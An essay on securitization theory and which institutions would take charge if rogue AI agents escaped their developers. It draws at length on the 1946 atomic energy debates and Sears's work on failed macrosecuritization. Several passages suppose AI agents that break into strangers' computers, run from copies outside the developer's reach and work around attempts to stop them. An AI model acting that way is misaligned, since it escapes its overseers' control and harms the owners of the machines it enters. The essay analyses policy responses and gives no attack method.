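# Securitization theory and the political response to rogue AI agents

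## How securitization theory explains the making of a security threat

Securitization theory, from the field of international relations, explains how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. It began in the late 1980s with Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues, known as the Copenhagen School. They hold that an issue leaves ordinary politics when someone in authority describes it as a threat to survival and the people whose consent matters accept the description. A government can then handle it through secrecy, emergency powers and security agencies to a degree that those people would not have tolerated before.

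Securitization theory bears on who would take charge if several thousand AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) slipped out of their developer's control and started breaking into other people's machines. It could be the developer, the police, an intelligence agency, the armed forces or a civilian safety body, meaning a non-military public body that tests or regulates AI, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The theory gives reasons to expect that the choice would depend partly on whether officials describe the event, in its first days, as a product failure, a crime or an attack on the nation, and not only on who could do the job best. The question has been less hypothetical since July 2026, when the first of several real incidents became public.

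A rogue AI agent is an AI system that takes consequential actions that neither its developer nor its user authorized and that they do not control at the time. An agent that steals passwords on a criminal's instructions is not rogue, because its user authorized the theft. An agent that deletes the wrong files but stops when its user tells it to is not rogue either, because it is still under control. An outbreak is many rogue AI agents acting on outside computer systems at once, and it may or may not continue after the developer intervenes. If the agents depend on the developer's servers, the developer can end the outbreak by cutting them off. If they run from copies of the model on machines elsewhere, the developer cannot do this, and somebody needs the legal power to act on computers that belong to strangers. Neither term is quite neutral. "Rogue" suggests a culprit and "outbreak" suggests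 a disease, and securitization theory is about how such suggestions affect policy.

### Security as a speech act

In securitization theory's founding text, the book chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver (1995) disagreed with scholars and activists who wanted to widen "security" from military defense to the environment, welfare and migration. He thought they still assumed, like the traditionalists they criticized, that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. Wæver rejected both assumptions. He argued that the word has historically been tied to defense and the state, so calling a new problem a security issue gives the state a leading role in dealing with it, which may be the wrong role for the state.

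Wæver's account draws on the philosophy of language, where a speech act is an utterance that does something instead of reporting something. Saying "I promise" makes a promise, and betting and naming a ship work the same way. Wæver argues that when a state's representative says "security", the speaker moves a development into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means will block it. The speaker may also state facts, but the political function of the statement is to seek permission to use those means.

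For Wæver, a claim about survival carries a license that a claim about cost or fairness does not, because a state that loses the capacity to govern itself can no longer settle any of the other questions it was debating. A threat to that capacity therefore has to come first. He takes the model from war. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz had observed that the decision to go to war is political, but that once at war each side has to follow war's own rules, which push both toward using everything they have. Wæver thinks this sequence of challenge, resistance, escalation and victory or defeat can also occur where no soldier is involved, such as in economic pressure or migration, and nothing in his argument excludes software.

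*'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of two decades of research, describes the theory as agnostic about whether a threat is real. A danger such as a power grid failure can be real whatever anyone says about it. But the size of a danger cannot fully explain how governments respond, because some grave dangers never get emergency treatment and some lesser ones do. Somebody who believes that rogue agents are extremely dangerous can therefore still use the theory to ask what the security label would add.

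### From a claim to an emergency power

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a method in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They treat security as a particular type of politics that can appear in any area of public life, and they place issues on a scale. Non-politicized issues, at one end, are those the state does not deal with and the public does not debate. Politicized issues are part of public policy, which means a government makes decisions about them, spends money on them and answers for the results. The book defines securitized issues, at the other end, as existential threats that require emergency measures and justify action outside normal political bounds (quoted in Gad and Petersen, 2012).

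AI agents could fall anywhere on this scale. The issue is non-politicized as long as only a company's own engineers worry about an agent's misbehavior. It becomes politicized when legislators hold hearings and pass a law, open to challenge in court, that makes companies report such incidents. It becomes securitized if a cabinet then lets an intelligence agency seize servers without a warrant, on the grounds that the nation might not survive the delay. Countries can place the same issue at different points on the scale, and an issue can move back.

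Securitization starts with a securitizing move, a public claim that something threatens survival. The referent object is the thing whose survival the speaker says is at stake. Most often this is a state, but it can also be an infrastructure, a society's identity or humanity. Wæver distinguishes threats to a state's sovereignty from threats to a society's identity. He points out that society has no official representative, so anyone can claim to speak for it, and only hindsight shows whose claim had backing. *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction from E-International Relations, gives a practical reason for naming the referent object. A phrase such as "global threat" hides the fact that people do not face the danger equally, and asking whose security is meant reveals the differences.

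A securitizing move is only an attempt because, in the words of the 1998 book, "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". The audience is whoever must accept the move for it to succeed, which may be a legislature, a public or a head of government. If a minister declares that AI agents endanger the nation but parliament does not accept the claim, the minister has made a securitizing move without securitizing the issue. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives an unresolved example from AI policy, in which US officials have presented Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Whether they succeed depends on European firms, publics and policymakers, some of whom have commercial interests in the hardware and good experience of using it.

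Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde list three facilitating conditions, which make a securitizing move more likely to succeed but do not guarantee it. The first is the wording of the claim, which is effective when it follows a recognizable plot with an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. The second is the speaker's standing with the audience, which is more likely to accept a claim about survival from a defense minister than from a junior engineer. The third is the nature of the alleged threat. A claim needs less argument when it concerns something people already connect with danger, such as tanks on a border. Rogue agents are a mixed case, because a speaker can cite no past catastrophe but can draw on decades of computer worms and a good deal of fiction.

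If the audience accepts the claim, extraordinary measures that normal rules would not allow become possible, such as classification, emergency powers or the bypassing of ordinary oversight. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka add claims on the budget, military operations and the suspension of civil liberties. They also note that fewer options stay open and fewer people choose among them. The 1998 definition does not require a government to take any of these steps. The claim only has to resonate enough to make them legitimate. A government can therefore have permission to act and not use it, which makes it hard to tell whether a given issue has become securitized.

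### Why Wæver preferred desecuritization

Wæver's slogan, "less security, more politics!", expressed a political preference he had formed by watching Cold War Europe. The communist governments of the East treated almost any contact with Western society as a security matter, which gave them a pretext to act against the people involved. Western politicians who favored détente, including the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, responded by accepting the existing borders and regimes for the time being. This left those regimes with fewer threats to use as excuses. The peace researcher Egbert Jahn described the task as turning threats into challenges that governments could handle by ordinary means.

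Desecuritization is the return of an issue from emergency handling to ordinary political debate and regulation. Wæver thinks détente softened the Eastern systems, but he does not credit it with the revolutions of 1989. In his view, the systems collapsed when their elites stopped believing their own account of the danger. The speech act failed because nobody was willing to issue the call to order.

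The preference rests on a suspicion that the security label serves those in power. Wæver writes that "power holders can always try to use the instrument of securitization" to gain control of an issue. He quotes Thomas Hobbes, for whom the sovereign judges both what endangers the peace and what must be done about it. When one office makes both judgments, it can easily use them to serve itself, and Wæver does not think any definition of "real" security could prevent this.

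Wæver's discussion of the environment comes closest to the problem of AI. Some campaigners of the time wanted to call environmental damage a security threat because the word mobilizes people and money. Wæver collected the objections. Richard Moss warned that the response to organized violence gives power to military and intelligence institutions, and that such centralized responses suit most environmental problems badly. Daniel Deudney feared that talk of national security would encourage "us versus them" thinking, which draws attention away from a country's own part in the damage. Buzan leaned toward treating it as an economic problem and making producers and consumers pay for the harm, instead of "arming the state with emergency powers derived from an analogy with war". Wæver also noted that security had always been about a contest of wills, whereas pollution is mostly unintended.

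These objections apply unevenly to rogue agents. Deudney's applies well, because the more an escaped agent resembles a foreign enemy, the less anyone asks about the company that trained it and let it run. Moss's applies in part. Much of the remedy for rogue agents lies in changing how developers train and supervise them, which armies have no special skill in doing. But intelligence agencies do know how to find and remove intruders in computer networks, while they had no comparable skill for protecting the ozone layer. The point about wills is reversed, because an agent that pursues a goal and works around attempts to stop it looks like an opponent, whether or not it has a will. Officials will therefore think of rogue agents in security terms more readily than they did the environment, but this ease is not evidence that the security frame is right.

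The political scientist Rita Floyd does not share Wæver's preference. She argues that securitization can be just if the threat is objectively existential, the referent object is morally worth defending and the response is appropriate to the threat. E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security* quotes her as saying that such a threat endangers survival "regardless of whether anyone has realized this". Floyd thereby gives up the Copenhagen School's agnosticism about whether a threat is real, since her test requires someone to judge that. For rogue AI that judgment is in dispute, so her test cannot settle whether securitization is just, but it does identify what the parties need to argue about. Under her test, showing that officials securitized something is also not enough to show that they did wrong, as readers of Wæver are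 prone to assume.

### Humanity as the referent object

The early Copenhagen work dealt mostly with states and nations, which it placed at a "middle level" of world politics between the individual and the international system. States and nations easily cast one another as threats and have audiences ready to listen. Claims on behalf of single persons or the whole world have trouble finding such a threat or audience. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, returned to the level above states and nations. A macrosecuritization is a securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, and it places many smaller conflicts and fears within one overarching threat. In the standard case, the Cold War, local quarrels on several continents became episodes in the defense of the free world or of socialism. Climate change can work similarly. Kristensen and Mortensgaard,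 in *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, show how the planetary threat shapes the way people near the ice sheet and far from it come to see it as dangerous.

Two kinds of securitization matter for AI: national securitization, in which the referent object is the state or the nation, and humanity macrosecuritization, in which it is all of humanity. The second usually comes with calls for shared restraint. The Cold War was a macrosecuritization but not one of this kind, since each camp defended its own side. A speaker can describe the same danger either way, but the two descriptions point toward different remedies and institutions. Appeals to humanity have a poor record, which the political scientist Nathan Sears has examined in a study of failed macrosecuritizations.

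The theory itself suggests one reason for the poor record. An audience has to accept the claim of a threat, and no parliament of humanity exists to grant emergency powers. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka report that Buzan and Wæver regard the relevant audiences as very hard, perhaps impossible, to identify, and the reviewers object that this leaves half of the process unspecified. In practice, governments decide whether to accept the claim, and they consider who would gain. The review cites work by Scott, who found that attempts to securitize climate change internationally lost ground because some states did not want the United Nations Security Council to acquire new powers, which is different from doubting the danger.

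### Authority gained through routine

A group of mainly French-speaking researchers around Didier Bigo, often called the Paris School, agrees that people make security issues and do not simply find them. But Balzacq, Bigo and colleagues (2010) make the more basic criticism that Copenhagen scholars focus far too much on what professional politicians say and neglect the everyday practices that give those speeches their force.

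Bigo studies police officers, border guards, intelligence officers and the experts around them. Following the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, he treats them as a field, a social space whose members have different amounts of money, rank and expertise and compete with one another, yet share a sense of what counts as a threat. They gain influence through ordinary work, as they build databases, write profiles, exchange files and claim to know better than outsiders what is at stake. Gradually the field takes in neighboring problems, until migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking form what Bigo calls a security continuum. The same professionals handle all of them with similar tools, and other ways of understanding a problem, for example as one of social inequality, are overlooked.

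Two findings in the 2016 review illustrate this. Thierry Balzacq found that linking the databases through which European Union states exchange information had helped turn some officials into security professionals, without any declaration of an emergency. Tugba Basaran found that quite ordinary legislation had created the waiting zones where airports hold travelers, a measure many would call exceptional.

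An analyst who studies only dramatic speeches would miss securitization that happens through routine administration. AI could be securitized in this way. Suppose that an intelligence agency lends staff to a civilian testing institute, that the most worrying test results become classified, and that the institute then hires only people with security clearances. After some years, the agency might control most of what the government knows about rogue agents, without any minister having called them a threat to survival. However, the Paris School's approach has a drawback. If routine administration can securitize, the boundary between security and ordinary government blurs, and analysts may start to find securitization wherever a security agency is involved.

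### Risk as an alternative to threat

Many government measures are neither ordinary politics nor emergency measures. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, proposed a separate category for them. He distinguished threats, which directly cause harm, from risks, which concern the conditions that make harm possible. The response to a threat is to defend something against it, while the response to a risk is to govern those conditions through long-term precaution. Riskification means treating an issue as a risk in this sense. Corry developed the idea by rereading studies that claimed climate change had become securitized. He objected to the habit of treating risk politics as a diluted form of securitization, arguing that it has its own logic, advantages and dangers.

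Hunting rogue agents across networks and shutting down the machines they occupy is a defense against a threat, and it ends when the agents are gone. Rogue agents can also be managed as a risk, by requiring every developer to test its agents before release, restrict their permissions, keep logs, and retain a working way to shut them off. This work has no natural end, and it suits regulators and standards bodies at least as well as it suits soldiers.

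Riskification can do harm too. In *Riskification and the production of threat*, Aanonsen and Knudsen compared EINSTEIN, a system that detects intrusions into US government networks, with parts of Prevent, the British program against radicalization. Both belong to a general shift from pre-empting threats to governing risks, and Aanonsen and Knudsen argue that the constant calculating and profiling also marks people and things as dangerous. Few people keep watching a permanent program of precaution, which draws less attention than emergency powers do.

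### Objections to the theory

Securitization depends on an audience's acceptance, but the Copenhagen texts explain little about who that audience is. Balzacq has made this criticism for years, and Wæver concedes that the concept of audience needs "a better definition and probably differentiation". One way to address this is Mark Salter's distinction between popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, in each of which a speaker faces different expectations. In *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory*, Léonard and Kaunert later used a model from public policy research to connect the various audiences and trace how acceptance in one setting affects a decision in another.

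The most usable proposal in the 2016 review is to look for the enabling audience, the one whose agreement empowers somebody to act. In Paul Roe's study of Britain and the 2003 Iraq war, Prime Minister Tony Blair never won the moral support of public opinion, but he won the vote he needed in Parliament. This answers much of the objection when there is a vote or a signed order. It helps less when the decisive acceptance happens in a classified meeting, as some of it probably would with rogue AI.

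A related complaint is that researchers tend to judge success only afterwards, inferring whether the audience accepted a speech from whether emergency measures followed. Acceptance then can't explain the measures, because it is defined by them. McDonald (2008) makes a version of this criticism in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, where he calls the moment at which securitization happens under-theorized. Nicole Jackson suggested using policy change as the indicator, but policies change by degrees, and no one has established how much change is enough. Researchers have also mostly studied successful cases, which makes it hard to learn what success requires.

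Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for signs of acceptance that are independent of the measures, such as debates, polls, budget requests and court rulings, and by including cases in which the securitizing move failed. Curley and Herington did something like this for avian flu. Securitization succeeded in Vietnam, where the centralized state carried the government's message to the public with little resistance. In Indonesia, a decentralized administration repeatedly frustrated attempts by elites in Jakarta to securitize the disease. Since both countries faced the same disease, something else must explain the different results. The comparison cannot isolate the cause, because Vietnam and Indonesia differ in many other ways, but it is far better than inferring acceptance from the outcome.

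The hardest objection is that a speech may precede a decision without causing it. An agency may have had its plans and budget request ready for years, and a minister may have used the language of survival to explain a choice already made. Copenhagen School writings are ambiguous on this point. Wæver wrote in 1995 that something is by definition a security problem when elites declare it to be one, while the 1998 book requires an audience. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, finds two theories in these writings, one about the power of an utterance and another about a social process among speakers, audiences and circumstances, and he thinks they are in tension.

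Defenders of the theory have taken two approaches. Juha Vuori, who sides with Wæver, holds that the theory concerns what speakers do in speaking and was never meant to map social causes. A promise creates an obligation when it is made, whatever happens later, and a security claim likewise changes the standing of the issue and makes the speaker responsible for having raised it. This view is coherent, and its emphasis on responsibility is valuable, but it leaves to others the question of why an intelligence agency ended up in charge. Sociological scholars in the field try to answer that causal question by tracing events. They ask whether the agency's authority grew before or after the claim, whether the legal order cites the threat, and whether officials considered another body and, if so, why they rejected it. Only the second approach will do for a practical question about institutions, but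 the evidence it needs is often secret for decades.

### Five questions to ask of a case

These arguments reduce to five questions that one can put to any episode, whether it concerns a weapon, a disease or a piece of software:

1. Who called it a threat?
2. What did the speaker say needed protection?
3. Who accepted the claim?
4. What extraordinary measures followed?
5. Which body gained authority?

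The first four questions come from the Copenhagen School. The fifth draws more on the Paris School and on Moss's warning about military and intelligence institutions. It is kept separate because an agency may gain authority even though no audience accepted anything, or an audience may accept the threat and give the work to a civilian regulator. "Nobody" and "none" are valid answers to these questions.

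In an invented example, the interior minister of a democratic country goes on television during an outbreak and says: "AI agents that nobody controls have entered the systems that run our power grid. They threaten the survival of this nation. We have days to stop them, and our ordinary procedures take months." The statement closely follows the plot of a security claim, with a threat to existence, a deadline and, by implication, a way out.

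The minister calls the agents a threat, and the nation is the referent object, with the grid as the part of it under attack. The legislature is the audience that counts, because only it can set the ordinary procedures aside. Suppose it passes an emergency act within two days that lets the government enter privately owned servers without a warrant and classify technical reports about the agents. The signals intelligence agency would very likely gain authority, since it already has staff with clearances and experience of hostile networks. The civilian testing institute may know more about how the agents behave, but once the reports are classified, it can see them only with permission, and outside researchers cannot see them at all. If the outbreak began with a foreign company's model, the claim also has a ready-made adversary, and sharing data with that company's government starts to look like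 disloyalty.

If an interior minister says that a rogue AI agent threatens "the survival of humanity" instead of "the survival of this nation," the minister has much less standing to make the claim, and a scientific panel or a group of governments might carry more weight. Acceptance by the national legislature is no longer enough. Other governments, including rivals, also have to agree, and each will ask what it must give up. Suitable measures might now include a joint halt to running the model, inspection of data centers across borders, and immediate exchange of incident reports that companies and states would normally keep to themselves. These measures are still extraordinary because they override commercial secrecy and some sovereignty, but they require disclosure rather than the classification that the national claim called for. Authority might go to an international inspectorate or to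 a network of civilian institutes.

It might also go to neither. An inspectorate takes months to create even when everyone wants one, and the minister has said that there are only days. The signals intelligence agency already has the staff, the equipment and a government to give it orders, so it could end up with the work under either wording. The minister may also speak for humanity while asking the national legislature for the powers in the first version, in which case the answers to the second and fifth questions support different conclusions.

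## Atomic energy after 1945: international control proposed, national secrecy adopted

After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, governments had to decide whether to treat the new danger as a threat to the nation or to humanity. Within a year and a half, the United States had offered to hand the dangerous parts of atomic energy to an international body, the Soviet Union had refused the terms, and Congress had made most knowledge of the subject secret by default. The international plan was never adopted, but the secrecy rule is still in force. Many writers on AI and national security draw on this episode, usually through Nathan Sears's study of failed macrosecuritizations.

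### The scientists' warnings

Some of the physicists who made the bomb possible had worried for years about how to control it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in the United States, tried from 1939 to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, so that Germany could not use their results. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Katja Grace concludes that Szilard's effort had limited or ambiguous success at best and probably contributed to later censorship.

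In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt of a danger to everyone and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project before it produced a weapon. He thought that later control would depend on early trust. They refused. Within weeks of Bohr's meeting with Roosevelt, the two leaders treated him as a possible danger to the state, agreeing in a private memorandum to have his activities investigated and to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

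According to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government*, a movement for world control existed inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, before the first test in July 1945. In June, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, warned the War Department that the American monopoly would last a few years at most and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the confidence needed for any agreement on control. Szilard then collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Harry Truman. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, delayed the petition, and it never reached Truman.

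After the war the scientists could speak in public. They founded a federation and a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in 1946 published a bestselling essay collection, *One World or None*. Their case had all the parts of an effective security claim: a threat to civilization, a deadline (the day another country built a bomb) and a way out through international control. They were also highly respected, but for their physics, and the decision would depend on whether Washington and Moscow could trust each other.

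From 1944 to 1951, governments seriously considered proposals that would normally look naive or extreme, according to a history by Zaidi and Dafoe that Hatz summarizes.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In January 1946 the US secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on atomic energy. Acheson relied on a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, supplied most of the panel's technical thinking. Their March report began from the fact that producing power from uranium takes mostly the same steps as producing a bomb. If every country ran its own plants under a promise of peaceful use, inspectors would have to judge the owners' intentions, and the owners would know far more than the inspectors.

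The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous activities away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material, and do its own weapons research so that it would know what to look for. Countries could continue safe work, such as medical research, under license. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority would then be a violation, and nobody would need to prove what it was for. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and some time to respond.

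Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch presented it on June 14, 1946, telling the delegates they had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead". He kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only once the system was working.

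Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months. They could discuss controls afterwards, and the veto would stay. Each side had reason to fear the other's sequence, because Baruch's required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own program while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. The United States made agreement harder that July by exploding two bombs at Bikini Atoll in a test against warships. Truman wrote to Baruch the same month that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

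The UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Authority could not operate without the consent of the Soviet government, which was therefore the enabling audience. In the literature that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political maneuvering. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

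### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress was meanwhile deciding who would run atomic energy at home. The Army had controlled it since 1942, and the War Department's lawyers drafted a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission, allowed serving officers to hold its top posts, limited the president's power to remove its members, and imposed long prison terms for breaking security rules. May's House committee at first held only one day of hearings. Oppenheimer and other senior scientists supported the bill because they wanted a quick decision. Many of their younger colleagues went to Washington to lobby against it, and Truman withdrew his support.

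In December, Senator Brien McMahon offered an alternative bill with full-time civilian commissioners and a section headed "Dissemination of Information". In February 1946, news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic secrets. Senators rewrote the information section and retitled it "Control of Information". Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board that could review whatever it thought relevant to the common defense. After public protest, the senators limited its review to military applications. The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on August 1, seven weeks after Baruch's speech.

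The Atomic Energy Act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five civilian members and Lilienthal as its first chairman. It also created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that bombs and reactors use), and on using that material for power. Restricted data was secret from the moment anyone produced it, whereas under ordinary classification a document becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. The data stayed secret until the AEC decided that publishing it would do no harm. A person who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

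The rule could apply to people who had never worked for the government. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a journalist who had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications printed similar material.

Another clause tied secrecy to the talks at the United Nations by barring the AEC from sharing information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The talks were supposed to produce those safeguards but never did. The clause also shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Excluding a close ally from work on power stations suggests that the law was meant to protect a national monopoly more than to protect humanity from atomic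 war.

### Who gained authority

The Act formally gave civilians control of atomic energy. At the start of 1947, the AEC took over the Army's laboratories, plants and bombs, ending the Army's four years in charge of the whole enterprise. In 1948, the armed forces asked for custody of the weapons, and Truman refused.

But the AEC's main work was making bombs. Lilienthal had hoped to develop peaceful uses, but when he took office he found that the country had very few usable weapons. The stock then grew from about a dozen in 1947 to about 300 in 1950. The armed forces set the demand for weapons and had a permanent channel into the AEC through the Military Liaison Committee, which had grown out of Vandenberg's proposal and which Groves joined. The commissioners had to consult the committee on everything it considered a military application. It had no veto, but it could take its objections to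 the secretaries of war and the navy, who could take them to the president.

Secrecy affected civilian control less visibly, in a way close to what Bigo and the Paris School describe. The Act required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who would handle restricted data. Only scientists with clearance could learn the facts on which atomic policy rested, and they could not discuss those facts in public. In October 1949, after the first Soviet test, the AEC's scientific advisers under Oppenheimer recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Three of the five commissioners also opposed it. Their arguments were secret, so few people could weigh them before Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950.

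Some of the scientists who argued for restraint were later accused of being security risks. Edward Condon, a physicist who had advised McMahon's committee against military control, was directing the National Bureau of Standards in 1948 when the House Committee on Un-American Activities called him one of the weakest links in atomic security. The committee never proved that he was disloyal. The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953, on charges that included his old Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A review board found him loyal but recommended by two to one against restoring the clearance, and the commissioners agreed by four to one, citing his character and associations. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

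The government did not punish everyone who dissented. The physicist Hans Bethe campaigned publicly against the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and kept his clearance, and some who had signed the advisers' 1949 report faced no hearing. The danger was the discretion the system gave officials, who could remove a critic from the debate by questioning whether he could be trusted with secrets, without answering his criticism.

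In the Soviet Union, a security agency gained authority much more directly. On August 20, 1945, Stalin set up a special committee for the bomb without any legislative debate and put Lavrentiy Beria, the longtime chief of the secret police, in charge.

### Sears's explanation of the failure

Sears spent his short career studying why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. In *Existential Security* (2020), he argued that security policy should take humankind as its referent object, and that a national security frame could make such dangers worse. His doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, examined what happened when people tried to put humanity first. He died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, soon after finishing it. Critics have since used the thesis against Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a US government AI project.

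Sears defines macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope through extraordinary action, but does not bring about "a response by states that is sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

Sears argues that the great powers decide what counts as an emergency for humanity, because no world body can declare one. Two narratives compete for their attention. A humanity narrative makes agreement among them possible, while a national one leads each to put its own power first, until, in the words of the thesis abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Sears names three conditions that influence which narrative wins: how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence domestic advocates of each narrative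 have over the state, and what political leaders believe about the threat.

All three factors favored the national narrative in 1946. The war had overturned the balance of power, and only the United States had the bomb. The War Department had a budget, plants and allies in Congress, while the scientists had only a federation and a magazine. As for the leaders, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* describes Truman as only half persuaded of the need for international control and says that Stalin seems never to have considered it. That piece is the author's summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears and examines how nuclear weapons became entrenched.

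Sears sorted ten cases by whether the great powers came to agree that humanity was in danger and that extraordinary action was necessary. He studied three of them in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence from 2014. Four of the ten were at least partial successes: limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, banning biological weapons, repairing the ozone layer, and responding to the prospect of nuclear winter (harvests collapsing because of smoke from burning cities). The other six were international control of atomic energy, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss and AI. Four in ten is a poor record but not a hopeless one, though the sorting takes a historian's judgment and some of the cases could reasonably go the other way.

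### How well the explanation holds up

Under Sears's definition, a case counts as a failure if states do not reduce the danger enough, so saying that such failures leave humanity in danger adds nothing. Great-power consensus also explains little, because only the great powers could have carried out most of the measures in question, and their agreement to do so is very nearly the success itself. The substantive claim is that national security narratives prevent agreement that could otherwise have happened. Testing it, like testing audience acceptance, requires evidence independent of the outcome.

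In 1946, the wording of McMahon's bill changed from "dissemination" to "control" of information within weeks of the spy scandal, and his original version shows what Congress might otherwise have passed. This is good evidence that fear of a rival shaped the American law, but much weaker evidence about why international control failed. Stalin had put Beria in charge of a bomb program ten months before Baruch spoke, so a more generous American offer might also have failed, though nobody can know because the United States never made one.

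Rivalry alone probably could not have produced this result, whatever language was used, since the same two rivals later reached agreements on nuclear proliferation in 1968 and biological weapons in 1972. But these agreements do not prove that the narrative made the difference. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the proliferation treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. On this account, a change in who had the weapons made the treaty possible, and the language of common survival may have followed from that change. Sears can fairly reply that the distribution of power is one of his three conditions, but giving that condition more weight leaves less for the narratives to explain.

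In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) find a more fundamental cause in the system of sovereign states. Claiming that humanity's time may run out implies that this system cannot continue as it is. Policymakers within it tend to "eternalize" the danger, meaning they come to see it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this tendency in the atomic talks of the 1940s and again in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. The climate case is hard to reconcile with Sears's explanation, because the negotiations fell short even though the Cold War was ending and great-power rivalry was unusually low.

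The Biological Weapons Convention is the most questionable of Sears's partial successes. Belfield (2023), a colleague of Sears in the study of existential risk, asks in the tribute *Nathan Sears* whether it should count at all, since the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons program in history. The convention had no inspectors to detect the cheating. It succeeded if an agreement among great powers is enough, but Sears's definition of failure implies that the danger must fall, and it is hard to see how the convention met that standard.

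Belfield also asks why Sears did not include the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which seems an excellent example of great-power cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit these defenses, largely for reasons of national security, because each feared an endless race between defenses and warheads. Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 for similar reasons, since the United States had nuclear weapons and stood to lose if cheap germ weapons spread. These cases count against any strong claim that a national security frame rules out restraint, because it can support restraint when both sides think a race would leave them worse off.

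The ozone case gives a different reason for doubt. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and industry was already developing substitutes. Governments used timetables, trade rules and regular scientific reviews rather than emergency powers. Corry would probably call this riskification. If so, securitization of either kind contributed little to one of the best outcomes on Sears's list.

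Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, also object to the humanity narrative itself. They accept Sears's point that scholars had neglected threats to all of humanity, but warn that somebody has to define humanity and choose how to protect it. They fear that a powerful state could pursue its own interests in humanity's name. The Soviet government thought Baruch was doing this. An Authority that controlled the world's uranium would have had immense power, and in 1946 the United States and its friends held a majority at the United Nations.

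Sears's argument holds in a narrower form than the title of his thesis suggests, but that form is still useful. Shared restraint is unlikely when one country leads in a technology, a rival expects to catch up, and each treats the other as the main danger. The atomic case fits this pattern well, but it cannot be used to show that different wording would have overcome the rivalry.

### Where the comparison with software agents fails

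According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. They add that experts disagree about the risks and that the field moves fast and unpredictably. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match, because it can supply concepts, widen the range of proposals people take seriously, and show which policies will not transfer. This is a reasonable defense of studying the bomb, but rogue agents differ from the bomb in ways that bear directly on who should be in charge.

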